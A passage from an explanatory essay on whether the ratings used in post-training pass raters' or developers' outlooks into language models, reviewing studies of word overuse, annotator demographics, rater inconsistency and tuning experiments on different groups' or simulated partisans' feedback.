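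Hern didn't show that Nigerians had rated ChatGPT's answers. The worker in his example was a content moderator in Kenya, and the largest groups among the raters OpenAI surveyed in 2022 were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American.

The claim about Nigerian English is also doubtful. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identified 21 words, including "delve", that had spiked in medical abstracts since 2020 without an obvious reason and that GPT-3.5 used more than human authors did. The researchers searched collections of English from different countries and found no variety in which these words were especially common. But most of the collections contain only about a million words, and people use "delve" roughly once per million. If people in one country used it twice as often as people in another, the researchers would expect to find two examples in a collection that size instead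 of one.

Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, checked a much larger collection of online news. "Delve into" was most frequent in several Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, while Nigeria and Ghana were not near the top. This counts against calling the phrase distinctively Nigerian, but it doesn't refute Hern's narrower claim, which was about business writing and compared Nigeria only with England and the United States. The collection also includes articles written since ChatGPT's release, some of which it may have helped to write.

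The overused words changed from one OpenAI model to the next. Juzek and Ward counted these occurrences per million words in scientific abstracts:

| Word | Human authors | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.3 | 183 | 23 |
| groundbreaking | 1.0 | 39 | 18 |
| intricate | 6.2 | 163 | 316 |
| underscores | 4.9 | 60 | 1,049 |

"Delves" fell while "underscores" rose seventeenfold, which the raters' national vocabulary wouldn't explain if it stayed the same. OpenAI may have intervened, or raters may have begun to dislike words they associated with AI.

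Post-training probably contributes to the overuse. In a second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had a small Llama model continue 9,853 medical abstracts before and after post-training. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million words. This comparison can't separate the effect of raters' preferences from the effects of example answers and other post-training, so Juzek and Ward also recruited 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, to choose between two abstracts in a series of pairs. The abstracts in each pair had about the same length and content, but one contained more of the words that had become more frequent after post-training.

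After exclusions, participants preferred the abstract with more of these words in 52.4% of 4,039 choices. This preference was significant in the main test (p < 0.01), but that test treats every choice as independent, and about 213 people made the choices. One person's choices tend to resemble each other. The researchers also fitted a model that allows for this, but the published significance test for that model compares the preference with 0% instead of 50%, the rate expected if participants had no preference. Comparing it with 50%, using the same model's margin of error, gives a p-value of about 0.13, so the preference may be due to chance.

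If the preference is real, it could matter despite its small size, because tuning could turn a bias too weak for any rater to notice into a conspicuous habit. By the formula for penalized tuning, a 52.4% preference multiplies the odds of the favored abstract by 2.6 when b is 0.1, and by about 120 at OpenAI's 2022 setting of 0.02.

None of this tests whether raters' nationality matters. Juzek and Ward recruited nobody from Britain or the United States for comparison, and they removed abstracts containing "delve" because people had become suspicious of the word. An earlier experiment with Indian participants was inconclusive. Juzek and Ward suggest that age may matter, since raters tend to be young and most of the words were already becoming more popular. They also suggest that hurried raters may treat impressive vocabulary as a sign of quality. Ugwuanyi points out that companies instruct raters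 to reward correctness and consistency, which favors standard English over the raters' own. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give the same pairs to people of different ages and from different countries, under the same instructions and time pressure.

### Government rules on political content

Governments can also push companies to change a model's politics. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order on AI bought by US federal agencies. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* quotes its demand for "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology models should not favor, and it cites images like Gemini's. Companies can meet part of the requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies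 to write the principles into contracts. The order doesn't cover chatbots sold to the public, but a company that sells the same model to agencies and the public has a reason to adjust it for everyone. The order can't have caused xAI's changes of early July, because Trump signed it after them.

China's rules go further. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power. They cover training data as well as answers. A 2024 technical standard set a target that models refuse at least 95% of the test questions they ought not to answer. Engineers have to follow these rules whatever their politics, so researchers looking for the influence of Chinese developers' own worldviews would do better to ask about subjects on which the state has no firm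 position.

### Decisions and unintended imprints

The changes to Grok show that a few people can deliberately change a model's expressed views within days. They are not evidence that a group's shared outlook also influences a model unintentionally. A deliberate change of this kind happens on a specific date, the instruction behind it is often published, and deleting a line can undo it. An unintended influence would already be in the model before anyone wrote an instruction, and the people responsible might not notice it.

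Without its editorial instructions, Grok gave answers that resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini, although Musk owned the company and disliked such answers. This counts against a simple version of the imprint theory. Musk had to demand changes repeatedly, and some answers moved further from what he wanted. The three companies' models may have started out alike because they learned from similar web text or because similar people built them. xAI hired from the same small industry as its rivals, and its hires included the former OpenAI employee whom Babuschkin blamed for the February prompt.

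## Whether raters from different groups judge differently

A rater pool can pass on a group's outlook only if members of that group rate answers differently from other people. Researchers test this by recording raters' backgrounds and, in most studies, having people from different groups judge the same items. They usually find small differences between group averages. They also find that a person's demographic group is a very weak predictor of their individual ratings.

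### Differences between group averages

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) presented POPQUORN, a set of 45,000 judgments by 1,484 people matched to the US population by sex, age and race. In one task, 262 people each rated about 50 Reddit comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). Black raters scored the same comments 0.29 points higher than White raters did, after adjusting for gender, age and education. People aged 60 to 64 scored them 0.31 points higher than people aged 18 to 25. Scores did not differ significantly by gender or level of education.

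When 506 people rated how polite workplace emails were, college graduates gave scores about 0.15 points lower than people with a high school degree. Black raters found the emails slightly more polite than White raters did but the Reddit comments more offensive, so they weren't harsher about everything.

The statistical tests probably overstate how certain these differences are. They account for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for one person's 50 ratings tending to be similar. This matters most for groups with few members in the sample.

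Pei and Jurgens also suspect that mostly White people had rated the comments in the original dataset. White raters' averages correlated with the original scores at 0.66, and Black and Asian raters' averages at only about 0.4. Differences in sample size could explain this gap. Each comment received about nine ratings, perhaps six from White people and one from a Black person, and one rating is much noisier than an average of six. Given how weakly these raters agreed with one another, the extra noise alone would reduce a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.42.

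Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, avoided that problem by recruiting groups of nearly equal size. Their dataset, DIVE, has 637 raters in 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Each rater scored about 50 of 1,000 AI-generated images, shown with their prompts, for harm on a five-point scale. The probability that a Black rater would give a higher score than a White rater was 57%, and the probability that a woman would give a higher score than a man was 55%. For the youngest raters compared with the oldest, it was 50.3%, close to chance.

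The gaps shrank to 53% and 52% when the same people rated how harmful *others* would find the image. A company may therefore get more similar answers from different groups if it asks raters to predict other people's reactions instead of reporting their own.

Some disagreements were large enough to change whether an image was flagged. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five ratings, about as many as a company might collect. Of the 450 images in the "bias" category, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that panels of everyone else usually passed. The researchers had chosen images that earlier raters disagreed about, so the share would probably be lower for ordinary images.

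Lora Aroyo and colleagues built a similar dataset, DICES (2023), from conversations with chatbots. Its larger part covers 990 conversations, each judged by about 52 people, with raters in the United States and India. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) reanalyzed DICES along with seven other datasets. They estimated how much each rater's scores differed from other people's on the same items, then calculated how much of that variation was explained by demographics (age, gender and usually ethnicity) or by cultural region (based mainly on the rater's country).

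| Dataset | Explained by demographics | Explained by cultural region |
|---|---|---|
| DIVE (images) | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| DICES (chatbot conversations) | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| D3 (offensive text) | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Average of all eight | 5.25% | 5.08% |

These are shares of the lasting differences between raters. Ratings also vary because items differ and because raters are inconsistent, so demographics explain an even smaller share of all variation. If lasting differences between raters made up a fifth of all variation, demographics would explain about 1% of the total.

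Raters' cultural region improved predictions of their judgments in six of the eight datasets, even after the researchers accounted for demographics. In the DICES dataset, they estimated that 107 of the 990 conversations would seem unsafe to most raters from the more traditional region, evidently India, but not to most other raters. They estimated the reverse for 23 conversations. Across most of the datasets, about 10% of items seemed unsafe to only one region, or about 3% under a stricter standard of evidence.

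### Religion and politics

Few of these datasets record raters' religion or politics, which matter most for the question of developers' worldviews. An exception is a dataset that Deepak Kumar and colleagues published in 2021, in which people of varied religious and political leanings rated the toxicity of 107,620 online comments. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues report in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) that raters' religion, age and sexuality had the clearest effects on these ratings. Even mildly religious raters had significantly higher odds of giving a high toxicity score.

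Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to rate the same 150 requests to an AI from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum harm). Liberals, men and more educated people gave lower ratings, and people who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher ones. In Kumar's data, how important religion was to a rater predicted their ratings. *PluriHarms* did not find this, but its religious raters also tended to be conservative, and 100 people are too few to separate the two influences well.

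If the political result holds more widely, a mostly liberal rater pool would make a model slightly more likely to help with borderline requests. This is the opposite of what the stereotype of liberals as quick to see harm would suggest.

### How the choice of participants changed the preferred model

Groups also differ in what they want to talk about, which studies miss when they ask everyone about the same items. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) let 1,500 people born in 75 countries choose their own topics in 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants scored up to four models' answers to their opening message on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers ranked the models by how often each outscored the others, then recalculated the ranking for different groups.

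Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Different values may not explain these shifts, because the groups also asked about different topics. For example, Americans asked about abortion more often than participants in any other region. Some of the shifts may also be due to chance, since random samples of 100 people gave very different rankings of the top ten models.

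Kirk and colleagues then imitated a company's decision more directly. They let a small group of participants pick the model with the highest average score, and calculated how satisfied everyone else would be with it. Groups of 10 tended to make worse choices than groups of 100. The US sample as a whole was worse off when 100 American men chose than when a representative 100 did. When 100 White Americans chose, the sample as a whole was better off, but its non-White members were worse off.

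No model would have been most people's favorite. Even the most popular one in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favorite when shown with three others chosen at random, compared with 25% if participants had no preference. In the reanalysis by Saakyan and colleagues, demographics explained only 2.7% of the variation between raters here, less than in DIVE or DICES. Participants chose among finished models, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a company trained a model on their ratings.

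### How little demographics reveal about one person

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tried to predict how a particular person would rate a particular text, instead of comparing averages. They combined five datasets, including the POPQUORN ratings and a smaller part of DICES, for a total of about 148,000 ratings by 2,614 people in the United States. They then trained versions of a Llama model on different inputs. One version used only the text, while others also used the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number for the rater, or both.

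For people whose other ratings were in the training data, demographics improved the predictions somewhat. The identification number improved them much more, and adding demographics to it did not help substantially further. For people with no ratings in the training data, demographics made almost no difference.

The researchers found that the improvement demographics first seemed to bring came mainly from raters whose combination of traits nobody else in the test shared. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would. The model gained little or nothing for raters with common combinations, because it had learned the habits of individual raters and almost nothing about groups.

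Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, looked for a better way to describe raters. They had Google's Gemini write a short profile of a person's values from some of that person's ratings. A second model used the profile to predict the person's remaining ratings. On the four largest datasets, the profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in the original ratings. They carried more information than demographics in four of the five datasets that allowed the comparison, though two of those four were small and gave noisy results.

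The exception was OpinionQA, the set of US poll questions that Santurkar and colleagues used to test language models. Demographics predicted answers better there because they included political affiliation. Americans' opinions on public policy divide along party and ideological lines much more than their judgments about rude comments do. A rater's politics may therefore matter considerably more for answers about immigration than the studies of offensiveness suggest.

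The comparison also favors the profiles, because Gemini inferred them from ratings on the same task. A phrase such as "high tolerance for offensive language" mostly summarizes someone's past ratings and isn't a value in the sense that respect for tradition is.

Li and colleagues measured values separately from the ratings, with standard questionnaires on life goals, morality and empathy. Those measures and demographics together explained only 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, while the content of the requests explained 27.3%. When the researchers let the effect of one trait depend on others, so that education could matter more for some kinds of people than others, the share they explained rose to 6.9%. That figure is probably too high. The model used 24 terms to describe 100 people, and 24 irrelevant terms would be expected to explain about a quarter of the differences in those people's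 average ratings by chance.

### A worked example

Suppose two groups of equal size rate the same comment on a five-point scale. Their averages are 2.85 and 3.15, a gap of 0.3 points, which is about as large as the gap between Black and White raters in POPQUORN. Within each group, the standard deviation (the typical distance of a rating from the group's average) is 1.1.

Each group's average lies 0.15 points from the overall average, so the variance due to group is 0.15² = 0.0225. The variance within groups is 1.1² = 1.21. Group therefore explains

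0.0225 / (0.0225 + 1.21) ≈ 1.8%

of the variance. Knowing a rater's group reduces the typical error in predicting her rating from 1.11 points to 1.10, which is useless in practice.

Now pick one person at random from each group. If ratings follow a bell curve, the difference between the two has an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.1 × √2 ≈ 1.56. The member of the higher group gives the higher rating about 58% of the time. But if one picks several people from each group and compares their averages, the result becomes much more predictable:

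| People picked from each group | Chance that the higher group's average is higher |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 10 | 73% |
| 50 | 91% |
| 200 | 99.7% |

Individual differences average out as the groups grow, but the 0.3-point gap between groups remains. Pei and Jurgens can therefore be right that groups differ, even if Orlikowski and colleagues are also right that one can infer little about a person from their group. A reward model learns something close to the average judgment of its pool of raters, so group differences are more relevant to model values than one would expect from the low percentages.

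Still, raising the share of the group that rates higher from 10% to 50% would raise the pool's average by only 0.12 points. This would change the verdict on a comment only if its average had been just below the cutoff, though strong tuning would then amplify the change.

In a pool of only ten raters, chance differences in who signs up typically move a comment's average rating by about 0.35 points, slightly more than the 0.3 points it would move if one group entirely replaced the other. A few crowdworkers supplied most of the data for Anthropic's early assistant, so some of its answers may have depended more on those individuals than on any group they belonged to.

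A small average gap can also hide a few large disagreements. If two groups agree about 90 comments and differ by three points on the other ten, the average gap over all 100 is only 0.3, but group membership would explain about 65% of the variance in ratings of those ten.

Saakyan and colleagues give a possible example, a comment that begins "Disgusting!" and attacks the Roman Catholic Church. All five raters from more traditional countries judged it harmful, while none of the eight from more secular countries did. A few splits like this will occur by chance among thousands of comments, but the subject makes a real difference plausible here. Orlikowski and colleagues note that earlier studies found the strongest effects where the content concerned the raters' own group, as when LGBTQ people judged homophobic remarks.

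### Inconsistent raters

Demographics and values would both predict ratings better if people were more consistent, since neither can predict how one person's scores for the same thing will vary. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for raters in PRISM and PluriHarms who contradicted themselves. One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. When PluriHarms raters scored two equivalent requests, their two scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time.

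When Li and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of the requests, or about 28 of 150. They had selected requests that people were likely to disagree about, so these majorities were easier to overturn than most.

The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results toward leniency. But a strict rater who scores nearly every request above 90 can look consistent simply because her scores can't differ by much. Removing "inconsistent" raters might therefore remove lenient people along with careless ones.

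A company that applied such a filter might not notice that it had narrowed the range of opinion. Raters' demographics, ideology and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so the pool's demographics would look much the same afterwards.

Quality checks can also depend on whose judgment counts as correct. Mishra and colleagues measured how well raters gave higher scores to more serious cases and how well those scores separated serious cases from mild ones. Their first standard for the DIVE data was the verdicts of trained raters who followed written safety guidelines. By that standard, higher scores corresponded least to greater severity among Latinx and East Asian raters. When they instead compared each group with all the other ordinary raters, Black raters did worst.

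A company that scored its raters by how well they agreed with the majority would therefore tend to give Black raters lower scores, even though they did not stand out in this way when compared with the trained raters. The researchers warn against using their measures to exclude groups. The results also mean that a 3 from one group may not express the same judgment as a 3 from another, so part of a gap between groups' average ratings may come from how people use the scale.

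### Recruiting by demographics or by values

Demographic data is easy to collect before raters start work, and recruiting by it makes a pool less likely to miss an objection common in one group. Saakyan and colleagues recommend selecting for cultural region as well as age, gender and ethnicity. Demographic balance also matters for its own sake when raters decide on the public's behalf, a role Coyne calls authority.

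A pool of raters can match the census and still contain very few conservatives or religious people. If a company wants its raters to vary in worldview, it would do better to ask them about their politics and religion, at least for work on political or religious answers. The OpinionQA results suggest that, on political questions, this would reveal much more about the differences between raters than age or race would.

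Trial ratings may work better than any questionnaire for judgments about toxicity and safety. Sorensen and colleagues sorted the DICES raters into two groups by value profile, and these groups predicted ratings better than country, the best single demographic predictor. The two groups differed mainly in how sensitive they were to toxicity. When the researchers used four groups, each had a similar demographic mix, so demographic quotas would not have reproduced them.

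OpenAI's 2022 hiring test also used trial ratings, but to find people who agreed with its researchers. A company could use a similar test to find people who disagree with one another. It would need to repeat some items to tell a lasting difference in outlook from a careless answer.

Companies could also spend their rating budget where groups are most likely to disagree. Saakyan and colleagues had modest success in training language models to pick out items that raters from only one cultural region would consider unsafe. A company could then send those items to a more varied pool of raters. But the models did not reliably predict what raters from each region would say. Similarly, when Rastogi and colleagues told a small Gemma model to rate images as a member of a particular demographic group, its scores correlated with that group's real ratings at only about 0.23. Prompting a model to rate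 as different kinds of people is therefore a poor substitute for recruiting them.

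## Training the same model on different groups' ratings

Small differences between groups' ratings could disappear or grow during training. To find out which happens, researchers can tune copies of one model on different groups' ratings and compare the results. Ali and colleagues did this with real people, and other teams have since tried it with simulated voters and with raters from different countries.

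### An experiment with US and German raters

Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people online, about half in the United States and half in Germany, to rate a small model's answers to questions about gender, some of them insulting to women. The model, Wizard-Vicuna 7B, had no safety filtering. To get varied answers, the researchers sometimes told it to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, or to focus on equality.

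Each participant rated five of 1,761 question-and-answer pairs for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each quality, with about three raters per pair.

After adjusting for other traits, men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants. (The paper's abstract gives 27.9% for conservatives, which is the figure for sensitivity.) These percentages describe odds, so the differences in the share of people giving each rating are smaller. For example, if 50% of liberals agreed that an answer was emotionally aware, about 56% of conservatives would agree, and if 50% of White participants agreed, about 59% of Black participants would.

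The researchers then used DPO to tune seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each training pair consisted of an answer that participants had rated higher and one that they had rated lower. In each comparison, both groups contributed the same number of ratings. GPT-4o mini scored the tuned models' answers, giving toxicity a value from 0 to 1 and emotional awareness either 0 or 1. These are the average differences across the seven models:

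| Ratings used for tuning | Quality scored | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| White raters' instead of Black raters' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |

With liberals' ratings, about five more answers in every hundred counted as emotionally aware.

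Differences between groups' ratings of one quality, toxicity or emotional awareness, did not significantly affect models' scores on the other. For example, the models tuned on women's and men's toxicity ratings had similar scores for emotional awareness. Judging by the p-values in the table, though, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.02. Training on toxicity ratings can also change emotional awareness. When Ali and colleagues used everyone's toxicity ratings, emotional awareness rose by 0.068, not much less than the 0.083 gained from training on emotional awareness itself.

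### Why conservatives' higher ratings did not produce a higher score

Conservatives gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet the models tuned on liberals' ratings scored higher on it. This is possible because DPO trains a model on which of two answers was rated higher and ignores how high both ratings are. If one rater gives two answers a 2 and a 4, and another gives them a 3 and a 5, both pairs of ratings have the same effect on training.

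The groups' ratings must therefore have differed in some other way. One possibility is that they ranked the answers differently, as in this invented example:

| Answer written as | Liberal's rating | Conservative's rating |
|---|---|---|
| An empathetic person | 4 | 4 |
| A Republican voter | 2 | 5 |

The conservative's average rating is 4.5 and the liberal's is 3. But DPO would train a model to prefer the empathetic answer if it used the liberal's ratings, and the Republican answer if it used the conservative's. If GPT-4o mini rated the empathetic answer as more emotionally aware, the liberal's model would get the higher score.

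Another possibility is that conservatives more often gave both answers in a pair the same high rating. A pair with equal ratings has no better answer for DPO to learn from, so models trained on their ratings would have learned less.

The results also depend on the standard GPT-4o mini used to score answers. Its scores agreed with those of two human experts 85% of the time on 50 answers, but conservative raters might still have preferred the models tuned on conservatives' ratings. Ali and colleagues describe the differences as improvements, but the evidence that the models came to behave differently is stronger than the evidence that liberals' ratings made them better.

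### How far the result extends

The study had only 208 conservatives, who could contribute at most 1,040 ratings for each quality, and 138 Black participants, who could contribute at most 690. Because participants saw random answers, about half the answers would have had no conservative rater and about two thirds would have had no Black rater.

Each group's ratings therefore covered a different selection of answers, which may explain part of the difference between the models. The similar results across seven models don't rule this out, because all seven learned from the same sets of ratings. One check would be to split the liberals at random into two groups and compare models tuned on each half.

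People within each group also disagreed a lot. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A different sample of 208 conservatives might have produced a noticeably different model.

The models also differ from commercial assistants. All seven were "uncensored" versions, modified to refuse fewer requests. Two of them scored about 24% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, roughly what guessing would achieve. A commercial assistant with extensive safety training might change less in response to a thousand ratings.

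Ali and colleagues did not measure the political or religious opinions that the tuned models express, which is the main limitation of their study for the question of developers' worldviews. A model tuned on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness won't necessarily give more liberal answers about taxes or more skeptical answers about God.

### Raters compared with design choices

Ali and colleagues also varied how they collected and used the ratings. These choices usually affected toxicity more than the raters' gender did:

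| Choice | Further reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| A five-point scale instead of agree or disagree | 0.044 |
| All ratings instead of a majority vote | 0.084 |
| DPO instead of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method | 0.139 |
| All ratings instead of only unanimous ones | 0.203 |

The choice of raters affected the model's emotional awareness score about as much as the choice of training method. Training with DPO instead of GRPO raised the score by 0.055, and training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised it by 0.049.

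Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, 53% more than the 0.158 from training on the majority vote. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters contains useful information. However, the majority vote left one rating per answer, so the model learned from 1,761 ratings instead of 5,475. Requiring unanimity left far fewer, since raters disagreed about roughly 85% of answers.

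Averaging the ratings gives a fairer comparison, because it also leaves one rating per answer. Averaging reduced toxicity by 0.229, nearly as much as using every rating. But an average doesn't preserve disagreement either, since ratings of 3, 3 and 3 have the same average as ratings of 1, 3 and 5.

The majority vote may have done badly because there was often no majority. With about three raters and five possible ratings, the raters could easily all disagree, in which case the researchers picked a rating at random. This would explain why the majority vote did little better than a single rater's rating, which reduced toxicity by 0.146. A company with many raters per answer might lose less by taking a vote.

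Every method in the experiment made the models less toxic, and the methods differed mainly in how much they reduced toxicity. A larger effect on toxicity doesn't make the choice of method more important for a model's values. If liberals and conservatives want opposite answers about abortion, a better way of combining ratings won't settle which group's answer the model should learn.

The choice of base model may matter more than the raters or the method. Christian and colleagues needed about 100,000 comparisons to narrow the gap between reward models built on Llama and Gemma. That is roughly a hundred times as many ratings as Ali and colleagues had from conservatives. The gap between the Llama and Gemma models changed little when Christian and colleagues switched to a completely separate set of comparisons.

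### Feedback from simulated Democrats and Republicans

In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) tested political opinions directly, but with simulated raters. They tuned one copy of a model on feedback from a pool of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and another copy on feedback from a pool with those shares reversed.

The training used 500 partisan poll questions from OpinionQA. For each question, the model wrote eight answers that each chose one of the poll's options. A simulated Democrat preferred whichever of these options was most popular among real Democrats and rejected the least popular. Simulated Republicans did the same with Republican opinion. After tuning with DPO, the researchers asked both copies 160 other questions that divided the parties:

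| Model | Questions on which the two copies disagreed |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion parameters | 20.6% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 12.1% |

The team repeated the training five times for each model. Every time, the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback gave answers that were more popular among Democrats on average. If the direction of the difference were random, this would happen for any one model about 3% of the time.

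Two copies can also differ by chance. In a smaller experiment with a tiny Qwen model, the team replaced increasing shares of each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the whole population. The copies disagreed 31.9% of the time with separate feedback, 16.9% when half the feedback was shared, and 3.8% when all of it was shared. Chance therefore seems to explain little of the disagreement, although the team ran each version only once.

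The political effect sometimes spread to subjects outside the training data. When the researchers removed one of four broad subjects, such as economic policy and welfare, from training, the Qwen copies still disagreed on 34–40% of questions about that subject and kept most of the partisan difference. Mistral showed a consistent partisan difference mainly on economic policy and welfare, and the results for GPT-OSS varied with the subject and wording. A company that collects ratings on only a few political subjects could therefore change a model's answers on others.

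The effect depended heavily on how strongly the team tuned the models. With weaker tuning, the Qwen copies disagreed on only 3.1% of questions and the Mistral copies on 3.8%.

### How simulated raters exaggerate the difference

The simulation also makes each party unanimous. Suppose 60% of real Democrats prefer option A to option B, and 60% of real Republicans prefer B. In a pool that is 90% Democratic, the share who prefer A would be

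0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%

In a pool that is 90% Republican, it would be 42%. But in the simulation, every Democrat prefers A and every Republican prefers B, so the shares are 90% and 10%.

The pools are also unusually one-sided. Törnberg and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 1,884 Americans chose between AI systems. Republicans were more likely to choose Grok and Democrats to choose Claude, with a gap between the parties of up to about 20 percentage points. With only two systems, equally popular overall, a gap that size would split each one's audience about 60/40.

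The tuning formula from the 70/30 example shows how much these assumptions matter. Assuming A and B start out equally likely, two models tuned on opposite pools would give A this often:

| Pools | Raters who prefer A | Models give A, b = 1 | Models give A, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10, each party unanimous | 90% and 10% | 90% and 10% | Nearly 100% and 0% |
| 90/10, each party split 60/40 | 58% and 42% | 58% and 42% | 96% and 4% |
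| 60/40, each party split 60/40 | 52% and 48% | 52% and 48% | 69% and 31% |

Simulated raters have a much larger effect than real ones when tuning is gentle. Strong tuning on real ratings could still produce very different models, because the majorities in the two pools are on opposite sides.

Törnberg and colleagues present their design as a stress test, not as an estimate of what happens in today's products. They worry that users might choose models that suit their politics and each company would then train on its own users' feedback. In a simulation with 5,000 users and four models, this made small initial differences grow if users cared enough about politics and the models responded strongly enough to feedback. Training every model on the same pooled feedback kept those differences from growing.

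A model trained on politically balanced feedback can still give different users different answers. In another experiment, the team used balanced feedback but labeled each simulated user as a Democrat or a Republican. Mistral then changed its answer to 19–24% of questions depending on the user's party, while Qwen changed only 3–4%.

### When all the answers are alike

Raters can express only the preferences that the available answers allow. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer an answer that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If all four answers shown are secular, a devout rater and an atheist will have to choose for other reasons, such as warmth or length, and the reward model will learn nothing about their disagreement over religion.

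To see how common this problem is, the researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for travel advice, and chose among four answers to each. For most requests, the researchers had selected one answer at each end of a scale of values and a balanced one. The fourth was a Llama model's usual answer.

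The two scales came from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasize individual autonomy. In every country, people's preferences centered on the balanced answers but varied widely in all directions.

The team then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were on the secular side of one scale and the self-expression side of the other. Only 41% of the human participants' scores were in the region the models covered. The models leaned less in this direction in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi. GPT-4o did the classifying, and its classifications matched the researchers' labels 80–91% of the time.

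Companies usually produce the answers for raters to compare by running a model several times. Zhang and colleagues found that a set of four answers produced this way included a traditional one only 15% of the time, and one with survival values 30% of the time. If every request had the same chance of getting a traditional answer, 15% of sets would correspond to about 4% of individual answers:

1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 15%

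At that rate, a rater would need to see 23 answers to have a 60% chance of finding a traditional one. Recruiting more religious raters would help little, because traditional answers would be just as rare among the ones they rated.

### Asking the model for different answers

To solve this, the team had one model write all four answers together and told it to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this *negatively correlated sampling*, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%.

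Zhang and colleagues then tested whether models could learn more from these sets. They paired PRISM's opening messages with three collections of answers: repeated answers from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the deliberately varied answers. GPT-4o acted as the rater, always choosing the answer closer to one value, such as tradition. They trained two Llama models on these choices and had GPT-4o judge whether each trained model's answers were closer to that value than the original model's.

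The trained models won only slightly more often than chance with either of the first two collections, but about 70–90% of the time with the varied answers. A single model with the right instruction therefore produced more useful choices than 21 models answering independently.

Unlike real people, the simulated rater cared about only one value and applied it almost consistently. Because the same judge chose the training answers and scored the results, the experiment mainly tests whether a model can learn a preference. It doesn't show how much a model would change if a company recruited more religious raters. Asking a model for "diverse values" could also produce caricatures. And if a religious rater rejects a religious answer because it is badly written, that rating may train the reward model as if the rater preferred secular answers.

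The findings fit Bhatia and colleagues' explanation of why preference tuning hardly changed a model's position on abortion. They also suggest that Ali and colleagues' experiment may overstate the effect of changing raters in ordinary training. Its participants could choose between answers written from a Republican perspective and answers written from an empathetic one, a contrast that a company's raters may rarely see.

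### Models for different countries

Zhang and colleagues then used the varied answers to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people rated the same answers, so researchers can see how their opinions differ. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

Other researchers have begun to train separate models for different countries on such data. *PALMs* (2026), for instance, first translates the Hindi, Portuguese, French and Italian material into English, so that language can't explain differences between the countries' models. It also adds written reasons to the raters' choices, so the raters are not the only thing it changes.

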